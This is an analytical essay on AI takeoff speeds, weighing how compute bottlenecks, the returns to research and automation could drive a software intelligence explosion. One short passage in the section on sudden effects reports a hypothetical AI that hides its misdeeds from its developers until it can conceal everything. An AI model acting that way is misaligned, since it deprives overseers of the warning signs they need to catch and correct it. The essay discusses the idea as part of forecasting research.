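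The continuity argument is therefore correct about this model, in which weak AI researchers come first, speed up research only a little, and can be watched for years. But it is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of the acceleration comes at the end and the early years are a poor guide to how steep it will be. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still dangerous to ski down.

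The smooth curve also depends on the tasks being small. Suppose research consists of 100 equally important tasks, again with σ near 0. Automating the first task raises the human limit by 1%, and automating the 99th doubles it. Automating the last one removes the limit, and research jumps to the rate the AI workforce can manage. Task-by-task automation can therefore still end in a jump, for example if the last task is something like choosing which experiments are worth running and one new model learns to do it.

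The size of this final step depends on hardware. With σ near 0, a lab that has automated 90% of its tasks can use AI labour worth only about nine times its human staff, because any more would be waiting for people. Chan and colleagues' estimate implies that a leading lab could run AI researchers worth several thousand times its staff. Most of that capacity would be useless for research until the lab automated the last few human tasks, and would then become useful within a short time. In the meantime the chips could serve customers, like the rest of the reserve a lab builds by scaling early.

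Tadepalli assumes that each advance in AI automates the same fraction of the remaining work, not that automation rises by ten percentage points a year. Tadepalli estimates this fraction using time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Tadepalli combines time horizons with data on how work is spread across tasks of different lengths, and finds that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. A lab that had automated half its work would reach about 80%, 92%, 97% and 99% after one, two, three and four doublings.

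With σ near 0, each of these doublings raises the human limit by the same factor, about 2.5. If time horizons double at a steady rate, research capacity grows exponentially, without the sharp upturn of the ten-points-a-year case. The growth is still fast, since METR has found doubling times of four to seven months. But Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the growth in time horizons to software, so automation would proceed more slowly on a fixed stock of chips.

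These figures assume, for simplicity, that an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Some short tasks could stay hard for AI for other reasons. If AI got stuck at 95% of tasks, research with σ near 0 could never exceed 20 times the human level. Some human work also always remains in the model behind these figures, so the model is a good guide to progress as AI approaches full automation but a poor guide to progress afterward.

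### Longer rounds, bigger steps

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but in practice researchers design a better model, train it and then use it to design the next. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the "generation time", a term he borrows from population growth, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

If every round takes at least some minimum time, software can't become infinitely good by any particular date, because only finitely many rounds fit before then and each adds a finite amount. But growth can still be faster than exponential. If rounds last six months and each improves the system by a larger factor than the one before, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at six months.

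To see how this changes the earlier example, suppose a lab releases a new model every six months and its AI researchers always run on the latest release. Growth rates start at the levels that steady hiring had produced. The table shows how many times more efficient each release is than the one before.

| Release after automation | r = 1.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 4th | 2.2 | 1.3 |
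| 8th | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| 10th | 12 | 1.3 |

In the r = 1.5 case, the continuous equation diverges after 3.9 years. With six-month rounds, software efficiency stays finite past that date, and after three years the lab's software is about 110 times as efficient, compared with 1,700 times under the continuous equation. But the gap in ability between successive releases keeps growing. The first release is a smaller step than the lab's human researchers used to produce, and the tenth is a twelvefold improvement.

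Shorter rounds would give the lab more progress in smaller steps. With a release every three months, software would be about 270 times as efficient after three years, but the latest release would be only about twice as efficient as the one before it, compared with nearly three times for six-month rounds. After automation, then, making progress smoother can also make it faster. Ord worries about large steps in particular, because they would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm done by AI of intermediate power. Hadshar and Lintz gave a similar reason for preferring model generations that are close together.

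A lab can benefit from some improvements without waiting for a full training run. Ord lists loops that take decades, such as replacing the current method of printing chips, loops that take months, such as improving how models are trained, and loops that take seconds, such as rewriting the software that surrounds a finished model. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so they probably run out of improvements quickly if the rest stays the same. The six-month example probably overstates the size of the steps somewhat, since labs can use some gains between releases.

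Growth would diverge only if rounds kept getting shorter quickly enough. If each round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit within a finite time, and even a fixed improvement per round would add up to infinity. Rounds that shrink to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the first one's length don't shrink fast enough, because their total length has no limit. Ord thinks labs are highly unlikely to be able to bring the length of rounds arbitrarily close to zero, since each kind of improvement needs some minimum amount of time.

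Ord instead thinks growth could plausibly go through several phases. Human research produces steady exponential growth. As AI takes over, rounds get shorter and growth speeds up. When rounds reach their minimum length, growth settles into a new and much faster exponential, which later flattens as the technology nears its limits. Progress in this scenario is steady before automation and for a while afterwards, but the old rate doesn't predict the new one. Even if AI only made everything happen ten times faster, the curve would keep the same shape while each year brought a decade's worth of progress at the human pace.

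### Smooth capability, sudden effects

Christiano defined takeoff by economic output, but output and AI capability can follow very different paths. Yudkowsky expects the world economy to stay on trend until AI abruptly ends it, partly because regulation and slow adoption hold output back. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes up nearly all the time. If Yudkowsky is right, smooth economic growth would not show that AI progress inside the labs was also smooth.

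An AI's behaviour can also change abruptly while its abilities improve gradually. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants to act against its developers. If it could hide only 95% of what it does, they would still catch it, so it has reason to wait until it can hide everything. The developers would then see no small misdeeds from which to extrapolate.

*Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology. Suppose in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. The measure is how many years of progress, at the pace of the last two decades, these fields then make each calendar year.

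In the fast view Cotra describes, automated AI research produces vastly superhuman AI within months, while physical technology barely changes. That AI then takes months, weeks or even days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries. Anyone tracking batteries or spacecraft would see ordinary progress until shortly before the new technologies arrived, even if the software had improved without any jumps.

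Cotra suspects that most sceptics of catastrophic risk expect no takeoff. They may think AI will make research modestly faster, or that science will need AI just to keep up its present pace. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff. Some sceptics expect AGI within a few years, as the most worried forecasters do, but disagree with them almost completely about what will follow.

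In the slow view in Cotra's comparison, AI still improves AI at an accelerating rate, and the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. But this feedback also requires machines to automate the physical work behind AI, including making chips. People would see the effects in factories before AI could fully replace scientists. Hardware would still limit progress after AI had automated the thinking, so closing today's hardware gap would do more to smooth takeoff than if software could advance rapidly on its own.

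## Can software improve quickly if hardware stands still?

Software can probably improve quickly for a while on fixed hardware, though nobody has measured for how long. Labs use chips to test ideas and train new models, and some of their best methods help only at large scale. If research depends heavily on these uses, a huge AI workforce with a fixed stock of hardware would soon be waiting for chips.

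### Where research needs chips

Ord's growth equation counts the chips that run AI researchers but leaves out the chips those researchers would need for experiments. Researchers rarely know in advance whether a change to a model will help, so they train models with and without it and compare the results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments, meaning training that did not directly shape a released product.

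Labs also need chips for the final training run, since a better training method doesn't improve any model until a lab trains one with it. This run needn't use more chips than the last one, but it occupies them for weeks or months. Based on the OpenAI figures, the delay seems to be a bigger problem than the amount of hardware the run needs.

Some software improvements save little computation in a small model but a lot in a large one. If most past progress came from improvements like these, it depended partly on labs buying more chips, and the historical record overstates what researchers could achieve without new ones.

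### What labs' spending suggests

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu add experiments to the growth equation:

dA/dt = θ A^(1−β) F(K, L)^λ

K is research compute, L is research labour (human and AI), θ is a constant, and F combines K and L into total research effort. The elasticity of substitution, σ, now measures how easily labour can make up for missing compute, not how easily one research task can make up for another. It determines what a software-driven intelligence explosion requires:

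- If σ is above 1, extra labour can replace compute indefinitely. The condition is λ > β, or r > 1, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of research effort counts. With γ as compute's share, the condition is (1−γ)λ > β.
- If σ is below 1, the available compute puts a ceiling on research effort. Progress then explodes only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could set off an explosion by themselves in that case, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

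In the middle case, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, labour's share has to exceed two-thirds. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up only about a third of the cost of training models. If that is also labour's share of research effort, r has to be above 3.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one firm in one year. If a lab minimizes its costs, σ is roughly the percentage by which it increases compute per employee when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. They took headcounts from the data provider PitchBook and compute prices from chip rental rates. They took wages from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from sources such as job postings.

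The result was 2.58. Compute had become far cheaper relative to staff, and labs had bought so much more of it that wages shrank as a share of spending. That is what one would expect if compute and labour are good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried counting experiments instead of raw compute. Frontier models keep growing, and an experiment may have to grow with them to be informative. In this version the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run:

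E = x × research compute ÷ training compute

Here x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If they can learn what they need from runs a thousandth the size of the frontier model, x is 1,000. Chips got cheaper over the decade, but training runs grew faster than chip prices fell, so near-frontier experiments became more expensive even relative to wages. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they had no good substitute for experiments. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that research goes only as fast as its scarcer input.

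In this version, better software does not relax the constraint, because it makes experiments and the final training run more efficient in the same proportion, so E does not change. A lab with a fixed stock of chips could raise E by training a smaller frontier model, or by using AI systems that extrapolate from small experiments better than human researchers do.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the same company and year implies that research compute was about nine times training compute. The size of the ratio matters less than whether it changed over time. Assuming a constant ratio implies that every lab ran the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, so the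 second regression can estimate σ only from changes in headcount. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first is also shaky, since it falls to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently.

Both economists also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which now calls their findings inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues would like labs to randomise how much labour and compute each team gets. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

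The two versions differ mainly over how large a useful experiment has to be. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computation behind 36 training innovations that the developers of two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, adopted. About half needed no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half needed no more hardware than the equivalent of eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no computation, because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently.

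These figures leave out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale. The compute used for the more demanding innovations was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. Even so, Barnett projects that the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, far fewer than labs used to train frontier models in 2025. Finding a good idea therefore seems to take little compute. Confirming that it works at scale probably uses most of it, because many ideas that look good in small models fail in large ones, as a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 told an interviewer.

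### Unlimited researchers on fixed chips

Before anyone had estimated σ for AI research, sceptics used estimates from other industries. One estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. Tom Davidson responds to the sceptics in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a model in which labour and compute start out equally important. The table shows how much faster software would improve in that model if labour grew and compute did not.

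| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

Davidson considers a limit below 10 implausible and doubts any limit below 30, so he thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. A lab with unlimited researchers could do things that mostly have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory: design better experiments, run them at smaller scale, stop the unpromising ones early and optimise every part of its code.

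Davidson also questions the borrowed estimates. Economists typically measure σ while the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, but automated research could change that ratio many thousandfold. They also count workers without measuring whether those workers have become smarter or faster. The median guess among eight AI researchers surveyed was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best. σ also tends to be higher over long periods, because firms reorganise around whatever has become abundant. Davidson thinks AI researchers could reorganise a lab in days or weeks.

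The table supports Davidson about the start of an explosion, since σ hardly matters when labour has grown tenfold. When labour has grown a thousandfold, σ matters more than he suggests, because the results across his preferred range of σ already run from 10 to 32.

Some of Davidson's readers thought he had conceded too much. One pointed out that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labour had grown by three or four. If σ were low, extra compute should have become nearly worthless, and labs should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on it as chips got cheaper, but that share grew. Davidson accepted this as an argument against the simple model, but thought it had less force if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, because labs then have to spend ever more to run the same number. Rising spending on compute is consistent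 with both views, which is also why Whitfill and Wu got two very different answers from the same data.

Davidson estimated a 10% to 40% chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defined an explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware.

### SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) uses a thought experiment because data is lacking. It describes three companies, each with a total computing budget of 10 million H100-years (one H100-year is one Nvidia H100 chip running for a year).

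| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a frontier lab | Like a frontier lab that has expanded quickly | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp is a frontier lab of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same lab with 200,000 AI researchers that each work 50 times as fast as a person.

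SlowCorp would surely achieve much less than NormalCorp. The essay estimates that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's entire output in a tenth of a year or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and the essay's best guess is about twentyfold. Someone who expects automation to make little difference would need to explain why SlowCorp would not be far behind NormalCorp.

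AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times NormalCorp's labour if speed and numbers count equally. In the equal-weights model, that much labour produces a twentyfold speed-up when σ is about 0.89, which is within Davidson's range.

One reader objected that labs have adapted to their current mix of people and chips. SlowCorp would have 625,000 H100s per researcher and would hardly know how to use them. A company that had always worked that way would have automated most of its experiments and learned to complete training runs in a day, so it would do much better than a modern lab suddenly put in that position. The thought experiment therefore exaggerates how much SlowCorp loses and how much AutomatedCorp should gain. Another reader thought that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times each.

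The essay answers such doubts by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have similar computers. They could use the same reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that faster researchers would hardly help them. It would be a coincidence if extra labour stopped being useful at exactly the human level. This is a good argument against a ceiling just above today's pace, but it doesn't show whether the ceiling is 10 or 1,000 times that pace.

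People who train models for a living are often more skeptical. In *State of play of AI progress*, published on Interconnects, the researcher Nathan Lambert responds to a 2025 scenario in which AI makes research up to 1,000 times as productive. He thinks this would be possible only if the sole limits on research were how efficiently it uses compute and how hard it is to write code. In his experience, researchers explore data, build intuitions and gamble on large training runs. His team once found that a small dataset meant to teach a model to follow instructions also made it better at mathematics. He calls this a lucky find that a system could not have reached by steadily improving a score.

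Lambert also doubted that labs would let AI researchers freely use billions of dollars' worth of compute, since most of it goes to fairly safe improvements for the next model. Later evidence weakens that doubt. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. They also cite a comparison of research decisions in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time. Lambert's point that progress has depended on growing compute is stronger, because experiments have since supported it.

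### Gains that come with scale

By one influential estimate, better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain by training small models with one innovation removed at a time and measuring how much more computation each model needed to perform equally well. Most innovations saved less than half the computation. Together, the innovations they tested reduced it by less than a factor of ten, and adding estimates from other studies still left the total below a factor of 100.

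They then compared two designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM was a standard design for language models before 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a gain of about 350-fold. A change in how labs divide computation between a larger model and more data also became more valuable with scale.

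Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a total gain of about 3,400-fold at 2023 scale. Measured logarithmically, 88% of it came from these two changes. A lab that had stayed at a very small scale might have gained only 20-fold over the same eleven years, which is 1.3-fold a year instead of 2.1-fold.

Measured progress can therefore continue without any new discoveries. If labs keep training the same modern Transformer on more and more compute, its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over a basic Transformer stays the same. If hardware stopped growing, the advantage over the LSTM would stop growing too.

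This undercuts Davidson's reply that near-frontier experiments can't be a serious bottleneck. His evidence was that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past decade, even though the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of these experiments. But growing training runs could have kept measured progress steady even if discovery had slowed.

The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the results were extrapolated to 2023 training runs about five orders of magnitude larger. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and did not cover the training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant or agent. The 88% figure is therefore less certain than the finding that some gains depend on scale.

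Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, also concluded that the larger gains come from advances that depend on scale. Three improvements that work at any scale made a small model about 3.5 times as efficient, while published estimates for scale-dependent advances ranged from 10 to 50 times or more. DeepSeek-V3 is mixed evidence. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Software had therefore made up for a lot of missing hardware, but the innovations that helped most work best at scale.

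The value of a scale-dependent method depends on how much compute a lab has, not on whether that amount is growing. If labs had still been using LSTMs in 2023 and someone had then invented the Transformer, the labs could have had the 350-fold gain on the chips they already owned. A fixed but enormous stock of hardware would end the automatic gains from scaling up old methods, but it would make the next discovery of this kind a larger jump.

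AI researchers may need huge experiments to find such a method. Gundlach and colleagues warn that it may look modest, or even harmful, in small models. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a way of saving memory. It seemed to offer little when researchers tested it on small models in 2019, but became important as models grew. But the most valuable example, the Transformer, took very little hardware to develop. According to Barnett, its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips.

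### Better data

Epoch AI's review of software progress, by Anson Ho, estimates that software efficiency is improving about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. At that rate, models would have become a million times as efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which is hard to believe given how similar their designs are. Ho thinks scale explains part of the gap and better training data explains much of the rest. Models improved in the year before the review although training compute barely grew, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

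*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by Beren Millidge, argues for the importance of data by comparing two open models. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages. The later Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and quiz questions that suit the usual benchmarks. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure web content, such as old forum posts, but those benchmarks don't include them.

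Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author compared the contributions of data and model design in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The models were small, and small models probably benefit more from careful data filtering than large ones do. Patel and his co-author think the main achievement of design research was to make much larger training runs possible, so its benefits also came largely through hardware.

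If data matters this much, fixed hardware is less of an obstacle. Automated researchers could filter data in many ways and test each version on a small model. The gains may still run out, because filtering only selects from a limited stock of text. Distillation trains a small model on a larger one's output. The early model DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's ability for 3% of the training compute. A copy like this needs less compute but doesn't extend the teacher's ability, so distillation would let a lab run more AI researchers without making them any better. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

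According to Ho's review, software has been improving faster than most calculations of r assumed, which raises the estimate. But those calculations also credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, and correcting for this lowers it. Ho leans towards expecting strong compute bottlenecks, and gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. That estimate falls within Davidson's range, although the two are usually on opposite sides of the argument. The threshold is high, since five orders of magnitude equals five years of progress at tenfold a year, and a much smaller burst could still be too fast for safety work and regulation to keep up.

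### When idle chips release the bottleneck

If research labour can easily replace compute, idle chips hardly matter once AI does the research, and the objection to early scaling still holds. If it can't, AI researchers will be short of chips for experiments, and a developer that suddenly gets more will speed up a great deal.

Suppose automation multiplies a lab's research labour by 1,000. In the earlier million-chip example, the lab that was using 10,000 chips could then run 100 times as many experiments, and the lab that was using half could run twice as many. The table applies Davidson's equal-weights model to both labs and shows each lab's research effort relative to its level before automation.

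| σ | No extra chips | Twice the chips | 100 times the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 180 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 18 | 280 |
| 1 | 32 | 45 | 320 |
| 2.58 | 330 | 330 | 460 |

With σ at 0.5, nearly all of the danger comes from idle chips. Automation alone only doubles research effort, which reaches 4 at the lab that had used half the chips and 180 at the other lab. Early scaling works very well in this case, and later progress depends on how fast factories deliver chips. With σ at 2.58, Whitfill and Wu's first estimate, early scaling achieves almost nothing, because research effort rises 330-fold even if every chip is already in use.

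Extra chips would not always relieve the bottleneck at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that research may be limited by how well a lab can divide work among many AI systems and combine the results. Extra chips would then help only as coordination improved. If the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, the chips would relieve the bottleneck only if the lab used them for research rather than for a proportionally larger frontier model, though a much larger frontier model would itself be a jump in capability.

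A lab could also ease the compute bottleneck by moving chips from serving paying customers to running experiments and AI researchers. The more research depends on compute, the more a lab gains by cutting off its customers.

Davidson's preferred range for σ begins at about 0.83. At that value, early scaling helps but leaves a serious problem. If λ is 0.6, the lab with idle chips improves its software about 29 times as fast as before automation, and the lab that had already used half does so about 6 times as fast. Even a lab with no extra chips would improve its software about 4 times as fast.

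## Are the returns to automated research high enough to keep progress accelerating?

The returns may be just high enough, but nobody can tell yet. Most published estimates of the returns, r, are slightly above 1, the level at which fully automated research starts to speed itself up. Nearly all have margins of error that extend below 1, and most fall below 1 if research needs chips as much as labs' budgets suggest.

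No lab has automated all of its research, so economists estimate r from years when people did the work. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input over the same period. Almost all the difficulty is in measuring these two rates.

### One estimate, step by step

A lab can run more AI researchers when models get cheaper to run, so Tadepalli would ideally measure only how fast better software lowers running costs. Because the evidence on this is thin, Tadepalli averages four measures and gives half the weight to the one closest to the ideal. The last column shows the value of r that each measure would give if used alone.

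| Measure of software efficiency | Growth (log points a year) | Weight | r from this measure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running open models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, excluding cheaper hardware | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.4 |
| Training language models to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.2 |
| Training image classifiers to a fixed performance | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.1 |
| Training language models, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.1 |

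The weighted average is 0.92 log points a year, which means that software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient annually. For research input, Tadepalli uses the number of staff at frontier labs. Since late 2022 it has grown by 0.85 log points a year at OpenAI and by about 0.88 across AI labs, and the average is roughly 0.86. Then

r = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

Each doubling of cumulative research makes software about 2.1 times as efficient. A factor of 2 would be just enough to keep progress at a constant pace, so the returns to research (r) are only slightly above the level needed for progress to accelerate.

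Changing the weights can reverse the result. If all four measures counted equally, r would be 0.92. If the last one were dropped and the others kept their relative weights, r would be 1.26. That last measure comes from the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues and is probably too low for this purpose, because it leaves out new methods that a lab could discover for a large but fixed stock of chips.

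The most heavily weighted measure also has problems. It comes from a small set of open models between April 2024 and November 2025, while the staff figures go back to 2022. Its 90% confidence interval is 1.5-fold to almost sevenfold a year, which would put r between 0.5 and 2.2. The raw price of a given ability has fallen much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but cheaper chips and changes in pricing account for part of that. Developers also use extra computation in training so that the finished model needs less to run, and they can't keep doing this indefinitely with a fixed stock of chips.

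### Why the estimates disagree

Other researchers have studied other fields, partly because the data on language models is so poor. Erdil and colleagues (2024) used computer chess, where programmers have improved software for decades, and Davidson and Houlden used computer vision. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, compared software progress with the number of published papers in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson combined evidence from several fields with their own judgement in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

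| Source | Central estimate of r | Range | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Four efficiency measures, staff at AI labs |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision, published papers |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models, published papers |
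| Forethought | None | 1–4 | Several fields, with adjustments |

The ranges in the table are not strictly comparable. The ranges from Ho and Whitfill are 90% intervals, Tadepalli calculated the 95% interval for chess from a standard error, and Forethought's range is a best guess. Only one range lies entirely above 1, and it comes from the field whose research input is hardest to count.

The rate of software progress causes the most disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates for language models ranging from 1.5-fold a year for basic training at small scale to tenfold a year for all methods together. With lab staff growing by 0.86 log points a year, these rates give an r from about 0.5 to 2.7. The tenfold figure, from Epoch AI's review of software progress, probably includes gains from better data and larger training runs.

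Research input is uncertain too. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year. If everyone in the sector contributes equally to frontier models, the same software progress would give an r above 4. Counting papers in one field has a related flaw, because it misses ideas that come from other fields. For example, Ho and Whitfill note that language models use residual connections, which let information skip a layer of a neural network, but the idea owes much to work on computer vision. They suspect that a fuller count would show slower growth in research input, and so a higher r.

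Forethought gets its high range by adjusting upwards from an estimate of r = 1.4 for computer vision. Methods that improve a model after its basic training might raise r by up to a factor of two. Better training also makes AI researchers more capable, not just cheaper to run, which might raise r by another factor of two. Both effects plausibly raise r, but the sizes of the adjustments are guesses. Forethought then lowers its range to between 0.5 and 2 to account for a fixed stock of hardware, and this lower range is better for questions about software alone.

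### Counting chips as a research input

Labs added chips even faster than staff in the years these estimates cover, and Ho and Whitfill correct for this with figures from OpenAI since ChatGPT's release. Spending on compute grew by about 1.3 log points a year and staff by 0.85. They guess that compute takes up two-thirds of the research budget, and with that weighting total research input grew by about 1.15 log points a year. Training efficiency grew by about 1.1, so the ratio of efficiency growth to input growth was 0.96. If σ is exactly 1 and the stock of chips is fixed, only labour's one-third share of research input counts, so the effective r falls to about 0.3. The same correction reduces their estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and puts all their central estimates below 1.

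The size of the correction is a matter of judgement. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed, partly from poll answers, that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly. This gives compute a weight of 0.4 and labour 0.6, so the correction is much milder than a factor of three. Greenblatt put the chance that software alone could sustain an explosion at roughly 50%. He defined an explosion as a gain in effective compute of more than 500-fold above the existing trend, which is about five years of software progress at the historical rate.

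Greenblatt's first calculation contained an error, which a reader corrected. The corrected version goes as follows:

- Software improves 3.5-fold a year, or 1.25 log points.
- Hardware grows fourfold a year. Labour grows 1.6-fold after a discount for the difficulty of working in parallel.
- With the weights of 0.4 and 0.6, research input grows by 0.84 log points a year, so the ratio is about 1.5.
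- Multiplying by labour's weight of 0.6 gives 0.9. If software improves fourfold a year instead, the result is 0.99.

Greenblatt accepted the correction but also came to think that a doubling of training efficiency is worth about two doublings of research labour, because it produces better researchers. Estimates range from 1.7 doublings, based on small machine-learning experiments, to 2.5, based on studies of human productivity. A factor of two raises the 0.9 to 1.8, from just below the threshold to far above it. Because the result depends so heavily on this poorly measured conversion, it is hard to be more confident than roughly even odds.

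### Two conditions at once

Besides cheaper AI researchers, Tadepalli's model requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, and this condition looks easier to meet.

METR's time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Software accounts for 46% of that growth, or nearly 1.3 doublings a year. If each doubling removes 60% of the remaining human-only work, that work shrinks by about two-thirds a year. With the baseline elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, it would have to shrink by only about 28% a year to keep progress accelerating. On a scale where 1 is just enough, the returns come to 3.45.

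That figure depends heavily on the 15 tasks in METR's suite that took people more than four hours, because the 60% comes from fitting a curve to them. If the curve starts at one hour instead, each doubling automates only about 30% of the remaining work, and the 3.45 falls to about 1.4. If tasks were also such poor substitutes for one another that research went only as fast as its slowest part, the figure would fall below 1.

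To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli ran a simulation 200,000 times, each time drawing a random value for every input from a plausible range.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only automation is fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither condition holds | 7% |

The 49% is the share of draws that produced an explosion, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of one. The draws came from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and wider or differently centred ranges would change the figure. The model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments, which would lower the figure if included, and AI researchers with better judgement than any human about what to study, which might raise it.

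The comparison between the two conditions is more robust. The efficiency condition is the weaker one in 80% of draws, whether or not either holds. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

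### A threshold for today's AI

The estimates of r concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already speeds up research enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. They calculate that this would require one more unit of capability to raise research productivity by at least 15%, and their rough estimate for recent models is 9%.

The unit is one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. If switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research 15% more productive, the company would meet the condition.

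The 15% comes from the amount of software progress needed to gain one point on the index. Across models, a 2.7-fold increase in training compute (one log point) goes with a gain of about 6.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms help as much as extra compute, so each point takes about 0.15 log points of software progress. They also assume that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year, which makes the return to research 1. Each point of capability must therefore add about 15% to research effort for the next point to come at the same pace.

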